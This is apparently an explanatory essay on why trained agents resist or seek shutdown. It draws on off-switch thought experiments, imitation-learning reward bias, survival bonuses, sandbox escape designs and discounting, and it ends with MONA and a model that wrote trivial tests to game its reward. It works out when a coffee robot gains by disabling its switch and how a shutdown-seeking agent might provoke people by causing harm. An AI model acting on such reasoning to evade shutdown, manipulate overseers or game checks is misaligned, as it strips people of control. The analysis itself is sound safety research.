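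The same bias appeared in larger simulations. In one, a robot arm had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, and with the positive formula it failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must not fall over, the bias helped. The researchers replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward whatever it did. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. According to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), Hopper's own reward includes a bonus for staying upright that totals 1,000 over a full episode. The agent had therefore probably learned to do little more than stay upright.

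Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after a run ends. If the expert's runs end, the agent has to imitate that too.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how high the discount factor γ must be before an agent prefers looping to finishing its task. Suppose the agent earns R for each expert action and nothing for any other. At the last step, finishing earns R. If the agent instead takes a non-expert action, then an expert one, and repeats this forever, it earns γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and researchers usually set γ close to 1.

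They then trained agents in five small grid worlds. Two end only at the goal, and the other three can also end in failure, such as when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Find the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
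| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending (Kostrikov and colleagues) | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents whose rewards were always positive kept going until the time limit. In the empty room, a constant penalty was enough to teach the task perfectly, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalty. Where a run could also end in failure, the same penalty often taught the agent to end the run the quickest way it could, even by failing.

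Agents trained with the learned ending reward did badly at finding the red door. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the reward treating all endings alike, so that opening the wrong door could look as good as opening the right one. However, they tested their own version of the algorithm, not the original. Their preferred reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign and did best overall. Each percentage comes from only 60 runs, so the gap between 97% and 93% amounts to two or three runs, but the collapse under positive rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

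The problem was common enough that *DERAIL* (2020) included a test for it. The test consists of two tasks set in the same three-state world, where the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm with a built-in preference for long runs does well on the first and badly on the second.

A reward formula that can take either sign may still be biased in practice. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, used log D − log(1 − D) to train simulated drivers. A good discriminator usually recognizes the imitation, so D is below one half and the average reward is negative. Because a vehicle's run ends when it crashes or leaves the road, the negative average often pushes vehicles to do so as soon as possible,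 and this effect gets worse as the discriminator improves.

An earlier version of Konstantinidis and colleagues' system added 5 to every reward. The new version adjusts the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen positive level. With the same driving model, the collision rate fell from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another, averaged over seven training runs. The researchers say the original constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is optimal with respect to the discriminator. But it does change which policy earns the most reward, as their tests suggest. Raising the target level made the vehicles crash less, but beyond a certain point their paths also matched those of real drivers less closely.

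The opposite correction is also still in use. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that robots which earn positive rewards may "stay alive" and never complete a manipulation task, so it shifts the learned reward until it is always negative. Robot arms need this negative shift because their runs usually end in success, whereas drivers need a positive shift because their runs usually end in failure.

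### Survival bonuses

Engineers who train simulated robots to walk often reward them for staying upright. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied this bonus for a two-legged walker whose run ends when it falls. They trained ten agents with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5 per time step, and left the bonus out when scoring them. The default value of 1 worked best by a wide margin. Without a bonus, the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without ever taking a step.

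A walker that moved forward without falling would collect the same bonus as a motionless one, plus the reward for progress, so standing still was not necessarily the best policy. Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima, in which training gets stuck because every small change to the policy lowers the total reward. With a large bonus, a robot loses a lot of reward each time it falls, and it can hardly learn to walk without some falls along the way.

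*HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, still uses the bonus, adding a constant reward at each step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

Omitting such a bonus can defeat the purpose of a safety measure. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) gives a game-playing agent a penalty modelled on fear, intended to keep it away from danger. In one version, the penalty was small but never fell to zero. The paper reports that this effectively penalised the agent for staying alive, so ending the game became the best option and episodes got shorter.

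A larger example comes from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent that earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements. It also received 0.1 for each point of health it recovered and lost 0.1 for each point that its health fell. Starving therefore reduced the agent's reward, whereas walking into lava ended the run without a penalty.

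In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, the agent walked into lava. Just before it did, food, water or energy was nearly gone in 99% of cases, and the agent's estimate of its future reward was negative in 72%. The researchers call such states "depressed", but the behaviour in that 72% can be explained without reference to mood, because the off-value of zero was higher than the reward the agent expected from staying alive. This explanation doesn't cover the other 28%, and some of those deaths may have been mistakes.

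Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death. It stopped walking into lava and did much better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. They trained only one agent under each rule, but the effect is large and in the direction expected from the off-value.

### Emergency stops

None of these agents had an off switch that a person could press. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studis an emergency stop, which is much closer to one. A supervisor triggers it when a machine behaves badly. The method starts with a policy that imitates an expert, then adjusts it using a penalty of 1 for each stop and a term that keeps it close to the original policy.

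In one test with a simulated lunar lander, the researchers removed the penalty, so the adjusted policy should have stayed the same as the original. But the program treated each stop as the end of the run and assigned no value to anything after it. The lander learned to avoid being stopped, even though nobody had rewarded it for staying on, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers conclude that early termination alone was enough to make the policy avoid interventions "at all costs".

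They solve this by changing what the program records. The stop still ends the run, but the learning target includes the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued. With e equal to 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target for a stopped step changes from −e to −e + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The lander then loses only the penalty the designer chose for a stop.

The same correction works for the coffee robot. If the objective credits a switched-off robot with the 10 it would have earned by carrying on, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9.9, so the robot leaves the switch alone to save one step of work. A credit of 9.8 would make the two choices equal, and anything lower would give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

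If a designer leaves the value of being switched off at zero, the agent does better by prolonging a run when its expected future reward is positive and by ending the run when that reward is negative. Any later change to the rewards, such as a bonus for staying upright or a penalty for using electricity, can therefore change whether the agent prefers to be switched off, even if the designer only meant to improve its balance or reduce its power use.

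## Tasks that end when a goal is reached

LeCun's best reply to Russell was that the task ends when the coffee arrives, after which the robot has no more reason to stay on. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis set out the standard mathematics for such tasks in the theory of stochastic shortest-path problems. "Stochastic" means that chance affects where each action leads, as when a driver looks for the quickest way home through unpredictable traffic. The theory describes precisely how an agent gets to its goal, but it does not cover a robot that somebody switches off on the way.

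### Proper and improper policies

*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) summarizes the theory of these problems. The goal is a terminal state where the agent incurs no further cost. A policy is "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every starting state, and "improper" otherwise. The theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

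An example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis shows why the second assumption matters. An agent can go straight to the goal at a cost of 2, or stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step. Staying has the lower cost on any single step, but an agent that always stays accumulates cost without limit, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If staying had no cost, the agent could minimize its total cost by never finishing the task.

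Under these assumptions, the smallest expected cost from each state, J*, is the only solution of the Bellman equation:

J*(s) = the minimum over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J*(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability. The best total from a state is the cost of the next step plus the best total from wherever that step leads. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For a coffee robot with no off switch, the equation is J = 1 + 0.9J, so J = 10, meaning the robot needs ten steps on average to deliver its cup.

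### Where a switched-off robot fits

A robot that is permanently switched off cannot reach the goal, so no policy is proper if the problem includes that state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) calls such a state a dead end and extends the theory to cover it. The mildest extension allows dead ends as long as the agent can avoid them from its starting point, which the coffee robot can do by disabling its switch.

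This extension still assumes that improper policies have infinite cost. The assumption would hold for the coffee robot if its objective kept adding a cost of 1 for each step that the robot was switched off and the coffee had not arrived. Leaving the switch alone would then have infinite expected cost, even if the chance of being switched off were one in a billion. Russell's conclusion therefore follows from the usual assumptions, provided the robot can disable the switch.

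A designer who doesn't want costs to accumulate forever could stop them when the robot is switched off. The objective then treats a switched-off robot like one that has finished its task. This is easy to do by accident, because reinforcement learning programs often have only one kind of ending. For example, *The Reinforce Policy Gradient Algorithm Revisited* (Bhatnagar, 2023) treats tasks with separate runs as shortest-path problems with a single terminal state, and adds up costs until the run reaches that state. If a program records both "coffee delivered" and "switched off" as that state, no further costs are added once the robot is switched off.

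Kolobov and colleagues' second extension assigns a finite penalty, called K here, to failure. In their example, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller might miss the connection. Since missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket, a rational traveller takes the airline.

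With a plain penalty for failure, however, an agent that still has a faint chance of success may expect to do worse than one that has already failed, because the attempt itself is penalized and the agent will probably incur the failure penalty anyway. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take a penalty of K whenever it expects continuing to be at least as bad. If K is zero, the agent can give up without penalty and would do so immediately.

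Kolobov and colleagues' third extension handles failures that no finite penalty could represent, such as death on Mount Everest. Every route up the mountain carries some risk of death, so if death has infinite cost, every route has the same infinite expected cost. They instead rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal. They break ties by expected cost, counting only the runs that reach the goal.

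A large enough finite penalty for failing to reach the goal gives the same best policies as putting the probability of reaching it first (Theorem 7). With a smaller penalty, the best policies can be very different. In one example, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and fails half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action.

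*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* uses a compromise criterion called GUBS, which ranks runs that reach the goal above runs that don't, but doesn't require maximizing the chance of success regardless of cost. The drawback is that the best action can depend on what has already happened as well as on the present state, so a robot using GUBS might leave its off switch alone early in a run and disable it later.

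### When the coffee robot disables its switch

Let the one-delivery robot pay 1 for every step, plus K if somebody switches it off before the coffee arrives. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected cost satisfies

J = 1 + pK + (1 − p − q)J

so J = (1 + pK)/(p + q). If it disables the switch, it spends one step doing so and then needs 1/q steps on average to deliver the coffee, for a total of 1 + 1/q, or 11. Disabling the switch is cheaper when

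K > q/p + 1 + 1/q

which is 10 + 1 + 10 = 21. In other words, the robot disables its switch if the designer counts a failed errand as worse than 21 steps of delay.

| How the objective treats a switch-off | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit (K = 0) | cost 9.1 | cost 11 | leave it |
| Penalty of 15 | cost 10.5 | cost 11 | leave it |
| Penalty of 21 | cost 11 | cost 11 | equal |
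| Penalty of 100 | cost 18.2 | cost 11 | disable it |
| Probability of delivery first | 91% chance | 100% chance | disable it |

Russell claimed that the robot would act against its switch however small the chance of a switch-off. To test this, let disabling take d steps instead of one. The robot then disables the switch when

K > 1/q + d(1 + q/p)

If disabling takes no time, d is zero and p drops out of the formula. The robot then disables the switch if there is any chance of a switch-off, as long as K is above 10. If disabling takes even one step, q/p grows without limit as p shrinks, so for any fixed K there is a risk too small to be worth removing. With K = 100 and d = 1, the robot leaves the switch alone once p falls below about 1 in 890. Zador's complaint that the toy problem makes interference too easy matters here, because if disabling took 100 steps, K would have to be above 1,110.

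If only eventual success counts, Russell is right for every p above zero. The robot's chance of delivering the coffee with the switch in place is q/(p + q), which is less than 1. Since delay doesn't reduce its reward, the robot would spend a million steps disabling the switch to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

Designers may get this behaviour without choosing it. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to set the penalty, but they say a large enough one is usually easy to guess. In their tests on two sets of planning problems, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was also best when the probability of reaching the goal came first, and that policy was at least ten times faster to compute. These results give engineers a good reason to choose a large penalty. For the coffee robot, a penalty of 500 would make it worth disabling the switch whenever p is above about 1 in 4,900.

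### Between quitting and resisting

A low penalty creates the opposite problem. If the robot can give up by taking a penalty of K, as in Kolobov and colleagues' model, it does so immediately whenever K is below 10, because it would lose more by finishing the job. If K is between 10 and 21, it does the job and leaves the switch alone, and if K is above 21, it disables the switch.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent receives a fixed value for shutting down, and otherwise it pursues its normal goal. The agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely when the fixed value is too low (Theorem 1), or more likely when the value is too high (Theorem 2). In their simplest case, the programmers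 can avoid both problems by setting the value equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

For the coffee robot, the matching choice is K = 10, the expected cost of finishing the job. If disabling the switch took no time, this would be the only safe value, since the robot would quit at any lower K and disable the switch at any higher K. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with the same sharp division. An agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed reliably prevents a press, and an agent with the opposite preference reliably causes one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

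The coffee robot has a slight reason not to disable its switch, because doing so takes a step. This gives its designer a margin for error: when p is 0.01, the penalty K can safely be anywhere from 10 to 21. The margin narrows as a switch-off becomes more likely. If the robot sees its owner walking towards the switch and p rises to 0.5, it disables the switch whenever K is above 11.2, so a penalty of 15 is now too high.

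Thorstad objects that such results leave out what an agent could learn from a shutdown request. A sensible agent might take the request as a sign that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes might obey simply because they want it to. This is a fair criticism of applying the theorem to every future AI system. It does not apply to the coffee robot, whose objective contains only steps and a penalty, so its owner's reasons for wanting it off do not affect its reward.

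### How much equipment a finite task justifies

With one machine, the robot needs 10 steps on average to deliver a cup. If it acquires a second machine, it waits N steps and then needs 5 per cup. For a single delivery, the second machine is worth having only if N + 5 is less than 10, so N must be below 5. For an order of M cups, N + 5M must be less than 10M, so N must be below 5M.

The same reasoning applies to further machines. If each extra machine takes 100 steps to acquire and adds 0.1 to the chance of a delivery per step, an order of M cups takes 100(k − 1) + 10M/k steps on average with k machines. The robot chooses the k that minimizes this average.

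| Cups ordered | Longest wait worth accepting for a second machine | Machines worth having if each extra one takes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 5 steps | 1 |
| 10 | just under 50 steps | 1 |
| 100 | just under 500 steps | 3 |
| 1,000 | just under 5,000 steps | 10 |

All of these tasks end, and the robot has no incentive to acquire more equipment afterwards. But it can still have an incentive to acquire a lot before the task ends. With an order for a billion cups, for example, the robot would wait almost five billion steps to get a second machine.

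A single goal can justify just as much preparation if it is difficult. If an agent has probability q of completing one delivery at each step, doubling that probability is worth a delay of up to 1/(2q) steps. When q is one in a million, that is 500,000 steps. Delivering one cup of coffee and curing one disease are both tasks that end, but a researcher who expects to spend decades on a disease has good reason to build a laboratory first.

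A larger order can also strengthen the incentive to disable the switch, because disabling it once protects every delivery. If the designer applies the penalty to each cup still missing when someone switches the robot off, the threshold falls from 21 for a single cup to about 10.3 per cup for an order of ten.

### Shutdown as the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent had done some useful work. In shortest-path terms, being switched off is the goal state, and useful work such as fetching coffee is a step the agent must complete to reach it.

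They claim three benefits. One is that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as the machine's computing use falling below a set level, and could train the machine by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would also work for any job, because the designer would only have to change the condition for removing the obstacles to shutdown.

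The second benefit is that the agent can't keep working on its goal after reaching it, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker can go on counting its paperclips forever. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent might worry that its attempt to shut down would fail, and might want to disempower people first. They argue that people would probably try to stop the agent, so pressing the button would be more reliable.

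That reply is convincing if the agent only has to be switched off once. It is weaker if the agent wants to stay off. The theory of shortest paths assumes that an agent never leaves its goal state, but people can switch a machine back on. A robot that is penalized for every step it runs would therefore have a reason to wreck itself beyond repair, or to make sure nobody was left to restart it. Goldstein and Robinson think that agents seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to protect themselves than agents seeking temporary shutdown. But they also warn that an agent that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to be sure they were all off.

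The third and probably most important benefit is that the goal can act as a tripwire. If designers fear that an AI will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by breaking its codes. An AI that learned to do this would use the skill to switch itself off instead of attacking anyone else.

However, training might not produce the intended goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI rewarded for pressing a button may come to value the pressing itself, and might then disconnect the button to keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent comes to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves and may stay on to keep taking them. The imitation-learning agents behaved similarly when they went back and forth near the goal because each approach earned a reward.

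### Provoking people into pressing the switch

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection to agents whose goal is to be switched off. If such an agent can't reach the switch, it has an incentive to make somebody else press it, and causing harm is an obvious way to do so.

A version of the coffee robot example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it is on, and its owner promises to switch it off when the coffee arrives. If the robot works normally, its expected total penalty is 9.1. If it disabled the switch, the penalties would continue forever, so it leaves the switch alone. But suppose it can also pour coffee on the carpet, and each spill has a 30% chance of making the owner switch it off. Spilling then has an expected total penalty of only 3.3, so the robot keeps pouring coffee on the carpet until it is switched off.

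Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slow route to shutdown. Designers could cut a misbehaving machine's computing power until it was almost off and could do no more damage, rather than switching it off at once. If the delay before shutdown lasted six steps for the coffee robot, the total penalty for spilling would be about 9.3, and working would again be slightly better.

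This works less well for harder jobs. If doing the job honestly took 1,000 steps, the slow shutdown would also have to last nearly 1,000 steps, and the owner would have to stick to it. The owner may tolerate this when the machine has spoiled a carpet, but almost anybody would want the machine off immediately if it were threatening people, so the most harmful provocations are the hardest to discourage.

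Goldstein and Robinson also argue that designers could learn from failures. If an AI that should be drawing cute animals starts drawing disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers can switch it off, change the conditions and try again. This is an advantage over an AI that resists shutdown, but it depends on the first provocation being mild. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI systems only to test the development process, and then giving the deployed systems other goals. Those systems would have no reason to provoke anyone into switching them off, but they would also lack the tripwire.

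*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design meant to prevent manipulation. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could get out and press the button. Designers could also set puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make them easier than manipulating someone. An AI that solved them could shut itself down without having to upset anyone. If it couldn't get out, it would pursue a secondary goal of being helpful.

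Conitzer also shows how much has to go right. An informal theorem states that developers will never create a dangerous AI under four conditions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

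The proof is only a few lines long, and Conitzer describes its assumptions as strong. An AI might delay pressing the button while it changed the world to make its shutdown more certain, or create other AI systems to check that the shutdown had worked. Developers might also be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown, since they can't earn money from a product that keeps shutting itself down. If the sandbox held for years, people might come to depend on the AI and then lose its help when it found a way to reach the button.

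## Discounted returns and the effective horizon

In a shortest-path task, whether the coffee robot disables its off switch depends on the penalty for being switched off. Most reinforcement learning programs instead use a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount factor γ matters most because it determines both how much future reward the robot would lose if switched off and how much it gives up by spending a step on anything other than coffee.

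### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A designer can rewrite any discounted task as a shortest-path task. Suppose a run has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step, and the agent adds up its rewards at full value until then. To receive the reward on step t, the agent must first get through t − 1 chances of stopping, which happens with probability γ to the power t − 1. The expected total is therefore

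E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

which is the discounted sum. Hansen describes how to build this into an MDP. Every action in every state gets a probability of 1 − γ of leading to the terminal state, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. The expected number of steps before the run stops is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention the philosophical justification that the agent may die at any step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

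In the rewritten task every run ends eventually, so every policy counts as proper. This makes the mathematics easier, but Hansen warns that it can change the best policy, because an agent that never reaches its goal now has a finite cost. In Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's example, going to the goal has a cost of 2, while staying put forever at a cost of 1 per step has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is below 0.5, staying put has the lower cost, so the best policy never finishes the task.

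### Where the modeller puts the switch

The stopping chance of 1 − γ is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has no incentive to resist it. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the imaginary stop and the coffee robot's real switch-off are equally likely on each step, but the robot can reduce only p.

A designer could also leave the switch out of the model and include its risk in the discount factor, which would fall from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The endless robot's two choices then have these values:

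| Where the switch appears | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| In the MDP, as a state the robot can avoid | 5.03 | 9.90 |
| In the discount factor | 5.03 | 4.93 |

Both models describe the same physical switch and predict the same reward if the robot leaves it alone. But the robot has a strong incentive to disable the switch in the first model and none in the second, where disabling it wastes a step and changes nothing.

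This works only if the robot plans with the designer's model. If it learns from real runs instead, those runs would last longer after it disables the switch, and its estimates would eventually include the extra cups.

Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal to drop the discount factor and instead model any risk from delay as part of the environment. They call this elegant because it allows much more complex preferences about timing. But once a risk is part of the environment, the agent may be able to reduce it, which is how an incentive to resist shutdown arises.

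### When the endless robot disables its switch

For any γ, leaving the switch alone is worth q/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the endless robot, and disabling it is worth γq/(1 − γ). Disabling is better when

(1 − γ)² < pγ²

or, taking square roots and rearranging, when

γ > 1/(1 + √p)

For p = 0.01, the threshold discount factor is 0.909, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p = 11 steps. The threshold does not depend on the delivery rate q or the reward per cup.

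The square root appears because a longer horizon increases both the number of steps in which the switch can end the run and the reward lost if it does. If the risk falls to a hundredth of its former level, a horizon about ten times as long is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile again.

In the one-delivery version, the robot earns 1 for delivering its only cup. At each step it delivers the cup with probability q and, unless it has disabled its off switch, is shut down with probability p. With discount factor γ, leaving the switch alone is worth q/(1 − γ(1 − p − q)). Disabling it takes one step and is worth γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)). For p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, disabling the switch is worth more when γ is above about 0.942, an effective horizon of about 17 steps.

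| Chance of switch-off per step (p) | Endless: γ above which disabling pays | Endless: horizon | One delivery: γ above which disabling pays | One delivery: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.760 | 4.2 steps | 0.787 | 4.7 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 11 steps | 0.942 | 17 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.9901 | 101 steps | 0.9990 | about 1,010 steps |

The two versions differ most when the switch is rarely used. A robot that needs about ten steps to deliver its only cup has about a 0.1% chance of losing it when p is 0.0001, however far ahead the robot looks. Greater patience makes the lost step matter less, but it doesn't give the robot more to protect. LeCun's point that a finished errand leaves nothing to defend therefore also applies to some extent before the errand is finished.

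Russell's claim that a robot will disable its off switch "however small" the risk of shutdown is also false under discounting. For any γ below 1, some risks are too small to justify spending a step on disabling the switch. With γ = 0.99, a robot with no time limit leaves its switch alone if the chance p of shutdown at each step is below about 1 in 9,800. The claim is true only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

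Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general result, that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate a shutdown button. The proof considers an agent that would rather keep running than be shut down. If the agent is at all patient, there is some case in which it would accept a little less now for enough extra later. It must also prefer this trade to being shut down, so it will give something up now to avoid a shutdown later. A similar argument covers agents that would rather be shut down. The theorem establishes the direction of the effect for a wide class of agents, but it doesn't establish how much patience is too much, which for the coffee robot is a horizon of 11 steps.

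### How long a wait for equipment is worth

With the switch ignored, the second machine is worth a wait of N steps to the endless robot when

γᴺ × 0.2/(1 − γ) > 0.1/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γᴺ > 1/2. The longest acceptable wait is about 0.69 times the effective horizon. If the robot has only one cup to deliver, the comparison is between γᴺ × 0.2/(1 − 0.8γ) and 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), and patience makes very little difference.

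| γ | Effective horizon | Longest wait worth accepting, endless version | Longest wait worth accepting, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 68 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 692 steps | 4 steps |

Discounting limits how long a robot will wait, even for an enormous payoff. With γ = 0.99, equipment that multiplied deliveries by a thousand would be worth a wait of only 687 steps, about ten times the wait for a machine that doubles them. Discounting does little to deter the robot from acquiring equipment it can get quickly. If getting the equipment takes one step, a robot with γ = 0.9 will do it even if deliveries rise by only 12%.

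Disabling the switch can also justify a long wait. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the switch cuts the endless robot's discounted future deliveries by about half, so the robot would spend up to 68 steps disabling it, as long as it would wait for the second machine. Zador's objection that real interference takes time therefore makes little difference at this discount factor unless the interference takes quite a long time.

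These horizons are all measured in steps, and Thornley points out that an agent starts a new step each time it acts. So γ alone doesn't determine whether an agent is short-sighted in practice. With γ = 0.999, a robot that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of about 100 seconds, while a program that places one order a day has a horizon of almost three years.

### Discounting that leads to changed plans

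Multiplying by γ at each step is only one way to give later rewards less weight. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference between two rewards as they get closer. It gives a reward t days away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). With this weight, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. After 30 days they are worth 100 and 55, and the agent prefers the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual kind, can't produce this reversal because, as *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains, the relative importance of two future dates stays the same as they get closer.

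Lattimore and Hutter call a discounting rule time-consistent if an agent that follows it never changes its plans merely because time has passed. They prove that, among rules in which a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. This extends a result the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955.

Their worst case is an agent that gives full weight to rewards on the current step and the next, and none to later rewards. It can collect a single reward on any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 on the first step to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. On every step, the next reward is larger than the present one, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step, because after that the growth no longer makes up for the discount.

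A coffee robot could put off disabling its switch in the same way. Suppose it uses γ = 0.99 but multiplies all rewards after the present step by a further 0.4. Disabling the switch now is worth 3.96, working now and disabling it on the next step is worth 3.98, and never disabling it is worth 2.07. The robot therefore plans to disable the switch on the next step, but makes the same plan again when that step comes. It never disables the switch, even though at every step it prefers disabling it immediately to never disabling it.

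This is a poor safety measure because it depends on the robot failing to predict its own behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that such an agent's behaviour can be defined in several ways. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), following Strotz, distinguishes three types of agent. A naive agent keeps making plans it will abandon, a precommitted agent commits itself in advance, and a sophisticated agent anticipates its changes of mind. A coffee robot that expected its later selves never to disable the switch would disable it at once, since 3.96 is more than 2.07.

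*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses a discount rule under which an agent's effective horizon lengthens as it ages, yet the agent sticks to its plans. A robot using such a rule could leave its off switch alone for years and then disable it, as it had planned from the start. Its early good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do later.

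### Looking only one step ahead

If γ is zero, only the next reward counts. The coffee robot then scores 0.1 for working and 0 for disabling its switch or acquiring a machine, so it chooses to work. An off switch or piece of equipment can change this choice only if it affects the next reward.

A robot that values only the reward from its current step is useful only if it has a chance of delivering a cup on every step. If it had to walk to the kitchen first, it would have no reason to go, because walking and standing still would both earn nothing. Thornley expects that agents without any patience would appear to be "flailing wildly", since a single step may be as short as one small movement.

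For some jobs, a moderate discount avoids both problems. The coffee robot with its switch in place follows the same policy, and so delivers the same amount of coffee, at every γ from 0 to 0.909. A moderate discount may not work for jobs that require long preparation, because a horizon long enough to justify the preparation may also be long enough to justify disabling the switch.

### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to separate the agent's own planning from the foresight its job requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent with γ = 0, but add a second term to its reward:

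reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on. An agent trained this way can learn useful preparatory steps, but only those the overseer thinks are useful.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using several steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, immediate reward and approval, but no later state or reward (Theorem 3.1). An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

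Researchers tested MONA in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. MONA and the method it was compared with received the same rewards, and differed only in whether a reward on the second step could reinforce what the model did on the first.

In the coding task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Lindner, one of the researchers, gives an example in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), in which a model tests a counting program only on an empty list and then writes a program that always returns zero. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on independent tests.

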